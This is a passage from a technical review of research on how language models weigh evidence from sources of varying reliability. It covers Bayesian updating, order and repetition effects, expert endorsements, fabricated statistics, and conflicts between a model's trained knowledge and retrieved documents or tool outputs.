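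Luna discarded more reports when the prompt warned that they were not always accurate. At low reasoning effort, the share it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When it did assess a participant, the reliability it stated fell only from 83% to 77%. Guo and colleagues' models kept much of their trust in a source after a warning, whereas Luna often discarded reports that were right four times in five. The models and tasks were different, but neither warning produced the right discount.

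Arnold and colleagues extended the game to twelve rounds and scored the reliability the model stated for the source as a forecast of whether each report was true. Scoring usually did harm if the model never learned the truth. In that case, Luna stated 50% in nearly every first round and stayed there. When the game revealed the truth after each round, Luna's figure rose from 51% to 76% as the record grew.

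This is close to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as (true reports + 1)/(all reports + 2). By the last round, the model has seen eleven outcomes. At the actual rate of 80%, about 8.8 reports would be true, and the rule gives 9.8/13, or 75%. Other models that began with little trust also ended between 74% and 80%. Opus began with more trust in the Black participant than in the white one and corrected both estimates. In four of the five configurations, the difference in trust between Black and white participants with identical records fell below two percentage points by the final rounds.

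These models can evidently learn a source's reliability from a short record with clear outcomes. Revealing the truth may not have been enough by itself, because every condition that revealed the truth also scored the forecasts. The task also made learning easier by using only one source and one kind of report, and by explicitly asking for the source's reliability in every round.

### Training on Bayesian updates

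One remedy is to train models on examples of good updating. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without such training often default to simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest flight. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal observer carried the skill over to new domains.

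*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what this training changes. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user with fixed but unknown preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. It is then told which flight the user preferred. The paper compares two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one trained on the user's true choices and the other on the ideal observer's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong because a few choices don't fully reveal a user's preferences.

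The version trained on these imperfect recommendations agreed with the ideal observer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the true choices. An untrained model was near chance. Training on the recommendations probably worked better because the true choice in an early round depends on preferences nobody could yet know, so it is a poor example of how to use the available evidence.

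The two versions also differed internally. The researchers could recover estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both, but the Bayesian-trained version's estimates were closer to the ideal observer's. That version also made better use of its estimates, since putting them into an explicit Bayesian calculation produced recommendations no better than its own. The version trained on the truth contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the other version's estimates improved its recommendations, though not to the other version's level.

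The flight task requires a model to infer a user's preferences from choices that are nearly always informative. This is related to, but different from, judging whether a source can be trusted. The results don't show whether a model with this training would ignore a predictor that performs at chance.

### Keeping the record outside the model

The other remedy is to track each source's reliability in separate software. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a system in which a central model can consult six other models as advisers. The software estimates the probability that each adviser's answer to the current question is correct, using the adviser's earlier results on similar questions and the central model's internal representation of the answer. Every adviser starts at 50%, and the software updates the estimates by Bayesian regression whenever it receives feedback on whether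 an answer was right.

The estimates have two uses. First, the software reduces the central model's attention to the text of less reliable advisers. This affects only their relative influence, so it can't help when all the advisers are bad. The software therefore also decides whether the central model should consult them at all. If T is the estimated reliability of the best adviser, the expected accuracy with advice is

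Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

where κ is the central model's accuracy on its own, ρ is its accuracy with good advice, and δ is how much bad advice costs it. Suppose T is 0.5, ρ is 0.85 and δ is 0.2. A model that is right 70% of the time alone would fall to 67.5% with advice and should answer by itself. A model that is right 50% of the time would rise to 57.5% and should consult the same adviser. Kawada and Kellis prove a more general version of this point, that no rule based on the source alone can be best for receivers of every ability.

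Feng and colleagues tested the system by replacing a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the harder group of tasks.

| Share of misleading answers | No advice | Advice without the record | Advice with the record | How often the system consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
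| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

Misleading advice eventually lowered the model's score by 16 percentage points without the record, but a model that had the record never did worse than it would have on its own. Phi-4, another model, showed the same pattern.

The system depends on having answers checked, which is often impractical outside a benchmark. But accuracy improved clearly when the system was given the outcomes of only about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total.

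## What sways models without making a source more reliable?

A model's answer can change when two passages swap order, when one of them appears twice, or when one states its author's job title. Such a change is a fault only if the feature carries no information about which answer is right. A job title may be quite informative, but a second copy of the same passage adds nothing.

### Order

In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models an image or a recording together with a user's description that contradicted it. To isolate the effect of order, they changed only the order of the attachment and the description, keeping the instruction to answer from the attachment at the start of the prompt and the question at the end.

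The models could answer 88% to 99% of the questions from the attachment alone. When the description contradicted the attachment, they chose the attachment's answer 10 to 28 percentage points more often if the attachment came last. On one set of photographs, Idefics3's rate rose from 67% to 95%. On one set of recordings, Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 6% to 31%, so it mostly followed the description in both orders, although the prompt told it to use the recording. When the description had nothing to do with the question, changing the order usually changed the score by less than 3 points.

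An ideal observer would ignore the order here, because the prompt specifies which source to use. In the vision tests, Li and colleagues also told the models to prioritize the image if the two sources conflicted. With that instruction, the order effect was still 89% to 145% of its original size.

The earlier study that reported "blind faith in text" had found the opposite effect of order in one model, but in its prompts the task instructions and a warning about errors moved with the text. Li and colleagues tried both layouts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Moving the image to the end lowered the share of answers that matched the image by 29 points when the instructions moved too, but raised it by nearly 10 points when the instructions stayed at the front.

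The last position isn't always the strongest. When Li and colleagues used two conflicting descriptions and no image, the effect of order ranged from −11 to +56 points. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models one passage on each side of a disputed yes-or-no question. The models kept their initial answer more often when the passage supporting it came first, though the difference was only 3.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 favored earlier items in all ten test conditions, though the effect was about five times as large in some conditions as in others.

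### Text against numbers

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compares order with several other features. Each case in its benchmark concerns a risk level between 0 and 1 that drifts from minute to minute. The model receives a list of timestamped readings, a verbal summary without figures, or both, and predicts whether the next value will be above or below 0.5. To create a conflict, the researchers generate a second series that leads to the opposite answer and summarize that one instead, so that exactly one source agrees with the truth.

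They tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 cases per setting, and took the answers directly from the models' probabilities, without letting the models reason first.

| Conflict | How the sources differ | Correct source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Only in form | Text or numbers, in alternation | Qwen3 models favored numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned more towards text, Gemma was balanced |
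| Recency | One covers later minutes | The newer one | The most consistent success across models |
| Reliability | Half the readings are missing, or a note says the summary came from corrupted data | The undamaged one | Lower accuracy than with recency for most models |
| Forecast | A tool's forecast contradicts the observations | The observations | The largest failures, with Qwen3 and Gemma often near zero when the observations came first |

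In every setting, the models were generally more accurate when the correct source came later in the prompt. Carletti and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rules of thumb, follow recency more consistently than reliability, and trust forecasts too much. How well the results support these conclusions depends on what a careful reader would do with the same prompts.

In the plain conflict, nothing in the prompt shows which source is right. A model that always follows the numbers will be wrong whenever the text is correct, so its below-chance accuracy in those cases shows a preference, not a mistake. Qwen3's preference for the numbers is defensible. The prompt describes the text as a summary of risk observations from the same period as the readings, and when a summary contradicts the data, the summary is more likely to be wrong.

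The two sources in the recency conflict hardly contradict each other, because both can be true. In one example, the readings are around 0.96 until 14:09, the summary describes low risk from 14:26 to 14:33, and the question is about 14:34. Because the risk changes gradually, the newer source is better evidence about the next minute, and an ideal observer would follow it. Success on this test therefore shows that the models can use one kind of information about reliability.

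The reliability conflict has a more serious problem, because missing readings don't make the remaining ones wrong. In one published example, the remaining values are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, all well below 0.5. The summary describes the risk as elevated at 16:50, when the reading was 0.36, and high at the end. The benchmark counts the summary as correct, but a careful reader would trust the readings instead.

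This example is typical. In the main experiments, the value to predict is at least 0.35 away from the threshold, while the series drifts by at most 0.05 a minute, plus noise of about the same size, so one late reading is nearly enough to determine the answer. If eight of 16 readings are missing at random, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the last three remains. Low accuracy on these cases is therefore weak evidence that models ignore reliability. The other half of the setting is a fairer test, because the readings are complete and a note warns that the summary came from partly corrupted data.

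The models' reliance on the forecasts is harder to justify. Some trust in a forecasting tool is reasonable, and the prompt describes the tool as having analyzed the same observations, though it includes no record of the tool's accuracy. But when the model can see the readings, the forecast usually requires the risk to jump by more than 0.5 in one minute, in a series that normally moves by less than 0.1. Order also made a large difference, although it doesn't change the evidence. Llama and Mistral were swayed much less by the forecasts. Since every forecast in the test was wrong, this may reflect good judgment or a general tendency to disregard tools.

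### Experts and majorities

Labels such as "expert" have some of the largest effects in this literature. In Ravikiran and Vohra's audit of 220,000 answers to multiple-choice questions in five languages, the overall flip rate was 41.1% for the expert label and 12.5% for the majority label, but rates varied widely between models.

| Model | "A subject expert" | A source "correct 90% of the time" | "Most people" | "Another AI assistant" |
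|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 58.6% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 25.9% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.6% | 9.1% | 7.0% |

All four models changed more answers when a source was described only as an "expert" than when it was described as 90% accurate. Both responses can be proportionate to the source's reliability only if experts are right more than 90% of the time. That is a generous assumption for questions that the models answered correctly only about half the time.

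It doesn't follow that the models trust experts too much. Ravikiran and Vohra also ran versions in which the expert named the correct option. Accuracy was 84.9% in those, 30.0% when the expert was wrong, and 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence in place of the claim. If experts are right with probability q, the models' expected accuracy with an expert's answer is

30.0% + 54.9% × q

This exceeds 49.9% as soon as experts are right more than 36% of the time. With experts who are right 80% of the time, the models would score about 74%, which is less than the 80% they would get by copying every answer. On these questions, then, a genuine expert might deserve more weight than the models give. (The calculation assumes that experts' real mistakes would be no more tempting than the randomly chosen wrong options in the audit.)

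*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise, such as medical students, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. Endorsements from people with more expertise generally had more influence, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a physician's endorsement of the right answer on medical exam questions raised accuracy from 54% to 92%, and an endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it to 19%. Physicians' endorsements would therefore raise the model's overall accuracy if physicians were right more than about 48% of the time. The paper calls the pattern authority bias, but if titles track accuracy, an ideal observer with the same information would also give more weight to endorsers with more expertise.

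Models have less reason to defer to a source when the prompt contains the evidence needed to answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. Either "another assistant" or an assistant described as specialized in the field then disagreed. In the cleanest comparison, both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument and only the description of the source differed. The specialist label made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude-Opus-4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points.

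The disagreement itself lowered accuracy more than the label did. Tang and Lin show that if a model is initially right with probability a, revising its answers improves accuracy only when it changes wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as right ones. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini was initially right 91.8% of the time, so it needed a ratio of about 11. It changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.5, and its accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

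However, the other assistant in this experiment always took the opposite side, so it was wrong whenever the model was right, or about 92% of the time. Nothing in the prompt revealed this. A real specialist would presumably agree with most of the correct answers and disagree mainly when there was a reason to. The size of the loss therefore reflects the other assistant's high error rate as well as the model's deference, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two labels.

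Small changes in wording also mattered. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the description of the expert cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%, while adding a track record raised them only to 8.8%. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed almost no response to the caveat but reversed nearly twice as often with the track record. Any source may be wrong, so the caveat adds little literal information, though a reader might take it as a hint that the writer has doubts.

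### Types of source and repetition

A source's type, like a title, can be informative. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, companies and places. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of each answer.

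Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Much of this ranking is a reasonable starting point, since a civil registry is probably a better guide to a date of birth than an anonymous account. Schuster and colleagues deliberately avoid saying how models should rank sources, because institutions can also be wrong or captured.

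Repetition reversed the models' ranking of the sources. The researchers set one government table against social media information in three arrangements and compared each with the ordinary case of one table per side.

| How the social media claim appeared | Sources behind it | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| In two identical tables from different users | 2 | 33.9 points |
| In one table that names both users | 2 | 6.2 points |
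| In two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 30.0 points |

An ideal observer would respond equally to the first two arrangements, because both report that two users agree. It would ignore the repeated table in the third, because the copy adds no evidence. The models responded almost equally to the first and third, where the text appears twice, and much less to the second. All 13 switched to the social media answer when one user's table appeared twice, but kept the government's answer when one table named two users.

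Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. The effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media sources fell from 33 points to 7, even though neither type of source had appeared in the training data.

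Naphade found a similar effect with web pages from searches on 1,635 disputed questions. The test measured how often a model abandoned its initial answer as opposing pages accumulated. Distinct pages changed 63% to 68% of answers, depending on the model. Paraphrases of a single page changed 70% to 77%, even though an observer who recognized them as paraphrases would count them once.

This comparison is less well controlled than the one with tables, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were raw extracts from the web. One of the published examples of these extracts is a bibliography entry. Clearer writing may therefore explain some of the paraphrases' advantage. That advantage also appeared only as the number of documents grew. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, and they kept more of their influence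 when the prompt already contained evidence on both sides.

The effect of repetition on truth ratings varies by model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared four models' ratings of repeated and previously unseen statements in a simulation of social media. One model rated repeated statements as more true, one rated them as less true, and two showed no clear difference.

### The look of rigor

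Pradhan and Goley's test uses impossible statistics, a flaw in a source's content that becomes apparent only when the content is checked. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a figure, then give an estimate. One source describes a suitable method and may add valid or impossible statistics.

When this source alone disagreed with the other three, describing its method moved the models' estimates most of the way to its figure. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that extra movement. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had almost no effect, so the models weren't swayed by every imitation of expertise.

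The researchers also asked each model to review the source's claim by itself. They conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. For Claude Opus 4.5, this conclusion fits the results better in some subjects than in others. The last three columns give the source's share of the total influence on the estimate, which would be 25% if all four sources counted equally.

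| Subject | Reviews that identify the flaw | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the customer retention task, the flaw is a confidence interval that is far too narrow. Opus always caught it in isolation, and in the conversation the source had no more influence with the impossible interval than with only a description of its method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved much the same. These models didn't simply accept the fake figures, though an ideal observer would arguably trust the source less than if it had given no statistics.

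The advertising flaw is much harder to spot. The source reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) of 0.00003. But its 14 regions can be divided into two groups of seven in only 3,432 ways, so a test based on reshuffling the regions can't produce a p-value below about 0.0003. No model identified this problem in more than 23% of reviews, and three did so in 1% or fewer. Since the models mostly lack the skill to spot this flaw, they can't be neglecting to use it.

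Public health provides the best evidence for Pradhan and Goley's conclusion. The source reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although the measurements are too noisy to support a figure above about 0.75. Five of the six models identified this flaw in at least 75% of reviews. In the conversation, all six gave the source more influence when it reported the impossible correlation than when it reported the valid one. The models had an easier task in the review, however, because they were asked to look for statistical problems. They also criticized every valid claim.

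Models sometimes kept trusting a source after noticing the flaw. In the retention task, Opus questioned the interval in 15% of its written reasoning, but still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases. Sonnet called one interval suspicious but still gave the source's analysis significant weight.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent. They report that this made the models more skeptical in general but no better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, which is true of Sonnet but less so of Opus. On a scale where 0 means the estimate matches the other sources and 1 means it matches the source in question, the instruction lowered Opus's score by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid. Sonnet's score fell by 0.15 when they were impossible and by 0.17 when they were valid.

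### Salience or reasonable inference?

When a prompt gives no track records, any reader has to guess how reliable each source is. It makes sense to expect an expert to be more reliable than a crowd, a registry more reliable than an anonymous account, and a source that explains its method more reliable than one that doesn't. How much more reliable depends on how often such sources are right.

The effects of order and repetition are harder to justify, and both are clear examples of salience. A model might treat either as a hint, since people sometimes put a correction last or repeat what they are sure of. But the order effect persisted when Li and colleagues told models which source to prioritize, and repetition usually still reversed the ranking of sources after Schuster and colleagues told models to disregard it. The forecast results are only partly an example of salience, since a model may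 have reason to trust an unfamiliar tool, but not to trust it more because its forecast comes after the observations.

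## How does outside evidence compete with what a model already believes?

When a model could answer a question unaided, its parametric knowledge acts as a prior that competes with any retrieved document or tool output. An ideal observer would need stronger evidence to overturn a fact it knows well than one it half remembers.

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow a passage or their trained answer when the two conflict. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct names in passages with wrong ones, models tended to keep their trained answers, especially about familiar names, according to *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). Xie and colleagues later gave models fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, and the models usually accepted them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept 47% of their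 trained answers in the earlier study and abandoned 96% in the later one. The proposed explanation is that after a name is swapped, the other details in the passage still fit the original person.

Two studies from 2024 examined models' prior beliefs more closely. *ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou, related a model's use of retrieved information to the strength of its initial belief. Du and colleagues measured how persuasive a context is and how susceptible a model is to it.

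Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes the surprising finding that altered documents changed models' answers more easily when a fact was permanent than when it could change over time. An ideal observer would do the reverse, because a document is most likely to be the better source when the fact may have changed since training. Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate the problem, since documents from real searches seldom contradict what a model has learned.

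### A prior weight and a tilt

Kawada and Kellis tried to find one equation for how outside evidence competes with a model's existing beliefs. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, in eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, quantum mechanics, genetics and DNA sequences. A model solved each problem alone, judged a proposed answer in a separate prompt, and solved the problem again after a user or a tool had proposed that answer. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer before it was proposed.

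If q(y) is the probability of an answer y before the report and p(y) is its probability afterwards, the equation is

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + a) × e^φ(y)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent, 1 + a, is the *prior weight*. The *evidence tilt*, φ, is zero for every answer except the proposed one. For a proposed answer v and the correct answer t, the equation becomes

log[p(v)/p(t)] = (1 + a) × log[q(v)/q(t)] + φ(v)

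When the weight is 1, this is the same exponential tilt that described the effect of hints from professors and dogs. A weight below 1 flattens the prior, so the model behaves as if it had been less sure of everything it believed.

In the calculator example, 4 × 28 + 15, suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to the correct answer (127), 15% to 137, and 5% to 138. A calculator then reports one of the wrong values, with a tilt of 2.

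| Calculator's report | Prior weight | Probability of 127 | Probability of the reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 | 41% | 57% |
| 137 | 0.4 | 20% | 74% |
| 138 | 1 | 61% | 28% |
| 138 | 0.4 | 25% | 62% |

The log-odds of 138 against 127 start at −2.77, and the tilt adds 2. With a weight of 1, the total is −0.77 and the model still answers 127. With a weight of 0.4, the starting value shrinks to −1.11, so the total is 0.89 and the model switches to 138.

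At both weights, 137 is the more persuasive error because the model already gave it a fairly high probability. The difference in persuasiveness is larger at a weight of 1, so an ideal observer would also be swayed more by plausible answers.

### Weights below 1

To measure the prior weight, Kawada and Kellis proposed several wrong values for the same arithmetic problem and compared each value's initial and final log-odds relative to the correct answer. This weight is the slope of the final log-odds as a function of the initial log-odds. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested on arithmetic, and between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 other combinations of model and domain. The weight also depended on who reported the value.

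| Model | Weight when a user reports the value | Weight when a tool reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The tilts were between 7 and 36, which is large but not necessarily a fault. If a source is right 90% of the time and its mistakes could be any of 1,000 numbers, the formula for reports gives a shift of 9.1, because a mistaken source would rarely give any particular number.

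Kawada and Kellis conclude that every model discounts its prior, since a Bayesian would have a weight of 1. This benchmark depends on an assumption about the source's mistakes. By their own formula, the ideal shift towards v is

log[r/(1 − r)] − log ν(v)

where r is the chance that the source is right and ν(v) is the chance that a mistaken source names v. If every wrong value is equally likely, the shift is the same for all of them and the ideal slope is 1. But suppose mistaken sources name 137 three times as often as 138. A report of 137 then deserves a shift that is smaller by log 3, or 1.1, which exactly cancels the head start that 137 has in the model's prior (15% against 5%). If a source's mistakes had the same distribution as the model's own, the ideal slope would be zero.

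A model could therefore have a slope below 1 because it expects people to make plausible mistakes. This is a weak justification for the results with tools, because there is little reason to expect a calculator's mistakes to resemble a language model's. Yet all nine models gave their prior less weight when the report came from a tool. Greater trust in tools would justify a larger tilt, but not a lower weight on the prior.

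Measurement error may also have lowered the slopes. Kawada and Kellis acknowledge that their score for a model's initial support is noisy, rating it between 0.38 and 0.58, where 1 is a perfect measure. That much noise could make a true weight of 1 look like about 0.5. But it can't explain why the same scores give Gemma-4-E4B a weight of 0.60 with a user and zero with a tool.

The equation also predicts the effect of several messages. If the weight of 0.4 applies again with each message, only 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) of the original prior is left after two. As predicted, in a test with pairs of messages, a second message that agreed with the first added less than it would have alone, and later messages had more influence. An exact repeat had much less effect than the equation implies. By contrast, the models in Schuster and colleagues' study were influenced nearly as much by a repeated table as by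 a second source.

### Why the same evidence helps weak models and harms strong ones

A low prior weight does little harm when the prior is poor, and none when the model has no idea of the answer. But if the model is 99% sure of the correct answer, its log-odds are 4.6, and a weight of 0.4 reduces them to 1.8. A wrong report with a tilt of 3 then lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer to 24%. With a weight of 1, the same report would lower it only to 83%.

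Kawada and Kellis found a pattern of this kind when they proposed answers that were off by one. On problems that models almost never solved alone, the wrong answer raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. It lowered the rate from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems they always solved. The improvement on hard problems probably occurs because a report of 128 also makes nearby numbers, including 127, more probable. In their measurements, part of the tilt spread to other answers, so the equation's assumption that it affects only the proposed answer is an approximation.

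How good a source has to be therefore depends on who is using it, as it did with the advisers in Feng and colleagues' system. If a model's accuracy is G alone, P₊ after a correct report and P₋ after a wrong one, the source helps when it is right more often than

(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

as long as correct reports lead to better answers than wrong ones. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time alone, 95% after a correct report and 15% after a wrong one. Its threshold is 19%. A stronger model with rates of 80%, 98% and 25% has a threshold of 75%.

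In the arithmetic experiments, the better a model was at a problem, the more accurate a source had to be to help. For sources whose mistakes were off by one, this accuracy threshold started below zero in eight of the nine models, meaning that even a source that was always wrong would help. The threshold reached at least 68% in every model.

An ideal observer that judged the source accurately would never become less accurate on average by consulting it, so the losses show that the models were misjudging something. They don't show that models should ignore tools. With a source that is right 80% of the time, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when it helps, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

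### Mistakes the model would make anyway

For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer that a model gave most often on its own. They then compared how often the model adopted that answer with how often it adopted other wrong answers with similar errors. Gemma-4-31B, which rejected most wrong values, adopted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the others 6% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their own typical mistakes 99% of the time and the others about 65% of the time.

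Persuasion explains only part of this. On 77% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, the typical mistake was already more probable than the correct answer before the model saw any report. The model would often have made the mistake anyway, and the report removed most of its remaining chance of answering correctly.

Errors are therefore particularly dangerous when the model and the outside source share them. This can happen when a web page copied its facts from a source in the model's training data, or when one copy of a model checks another's work. Tests that replace a tool's output with an arbitrary wrong number will miss these cases and make models look safer than they are.

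### Rejecting an answer and then using it

The logic puzzles produced the most striking results. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, and a solution sets every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one.

When the twelve models were asked to solve puzzles and a user or tool proposed an invalid solution, they adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. When a separate prompt asked only whether a solution was valid, and let the models write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. Whether a model rejected a solution in that check made almost no difference to whether it used the solution in a puzzle. For example, Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 invalid solutions in the sample but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzles.

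Kawada and Kellis take this as evidence that a model can verify an answer without acting on the result. However, the prompts for the two tasks were very different. When solving the puzzle, the models had to give an answer with no working. When they had to check solutions under the same restriction, with a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve could barely tell valid solutions from invalid ones. The models that adopted a bad solution may therefore have had no opportunity to check it. Copying it also made little difference to some models' accuracy. Ministral-3B could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles alone, so its own answer would almost certainly have been wrong too.

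The physics and biology problems are a better test, because in one version the models could write out their working before answering. Ten of the twelve hardly did, typically using no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available. Gemma-4-31B wrote more. On circuits and DNA reading frames, it adopted 45% of wrong answers when its working was short and 21% when it was long, compared with 93% when it had to answer immediately. For this model, at least, much of the gap between checking and use seems to come from not running the check when it's needed.

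### Why another study found slopes near 1

Guo and colleagues, who tested hints from a professor, a friend and a dog, also measured how an answer's log-odds after a hint depend on its log-odds before the hint. The slope was between 0.9 and 1.1 for all nine combinations of model and source. The models kept essentially their whole prior, although the size of their shifts poorly matched the source's reliability.

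Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the hints came from users, and Kawada and Kellis's weights for user reports are the higher ones, from 0.30 to 0.85. Model size probably doesn't explain the rest. The hint study used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, but Qwen3-4B, which is in that range, had some of the lowest weights in the arithmetic study. The experiments also differed in several other ways.

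| | Hint study | Arithmetic study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Multiple choice with four options | Open questions with numerical answers |
| Comparison | One suggested option on each of many questions | Several suggested values for the same problem |
| Initial probability of the suggestion | 10% to 90% | Often below 0.1% |
| Reasoning before the answer | Yes | No |
| Measure | Share of sampled answers | Token probabilities of the answer |

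Reasoning seems the most likely explanation. When a model works through a question after reading a hint, it has to produce its own answer again, so its knowledge has another chance to affect the reply. If it must reply at once, it has read the proposed value but can't calculate its own first.

The slope may also depend on the probability the model initially assigns to an answer. It could be near 1 for plausible answers and much lower for those given almost no probability. Kawada and Kellis found a nearly straight line across their whole range, but the small curvature they report, up to 0.02 per squared unit of log-odds, could change the slope by as much as 0.4 over ten units.

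To decide between these explanations, a researcher could test one model with and without reasoning on the same set of multiple-choice questions. The researcher would suggest each option in turn and record both the sampled answers and the token probabilities. If the slope drops well below 1 only when reasoning is off, the low weights describe how models answer under pressure to be brief. If it drops whenever the researcher calculates it from token probabilities, the two studies were measuring different things. If it stays near 1 except for very improbable options, both sets of results could be right within their own ranges.

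### When the task says which source to use

So far, the model has had to find the true answer. Many tasks instead call for an answer based on a particular source. Someone who asks for a summary of a novel wants the novel's version of events, even if its history is wrong.

Sun and colleagues took questions that a model consistently answered the same way and built several tasks in which a passage could contradict that answer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage supported that answer, 33.7% if a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% if an implausible passage did. When the model had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its beliefs. Copying a sentence from the passage was the only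 task that the contradictions left largely unaffected.

The source the model was supposed to ignore therefore still had an effect in both directions. The comparison between plausible and implausible passages is less reliable, because the plausible ones came from existing collections while GPT-4o made the implausible ones by rewriting passages.

Models that grade other models' answers have the same difficulty. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked thirteen models to mark answers as correct if they matched a given reference, then replaced the reference with a random wrong answer of the same type. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons first fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 only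 from 97.6% to 95.3%. Unlike the arithmetic models, these judges relied too much on their own knowledge, so a low prior weight is evidently not a fixed trait of language models.

Jeripity Venkata proposes that the outcome of a conflict depends on the quality of the document if the model sees only a document, on how well the model knows the fact if it has already committed to an answer, and on the task if the task names a source. The experiments tested five models with false statements about people and creative works, such as the wrong director for a film.

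The evidence is strongest for the effect of the task. When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When the prompt said to use their own knowledge, the rate was 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. The second prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, which may explain some of the difference.

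The claim about commitment has reasonable support. After giving its own answer earlier in the conversation, Claude switched to the document's answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about famous ones. Three of the other models showed a similar difference, while Gemini's was too small to be convincing. But the prompt in this condition also announced that a "new source disagrees", which the prompt with only a document did not, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of commitment. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate of switching on famous subjects. In its results, that is the rate for obscure ones, and the rate for famous ones is 71.0%.)

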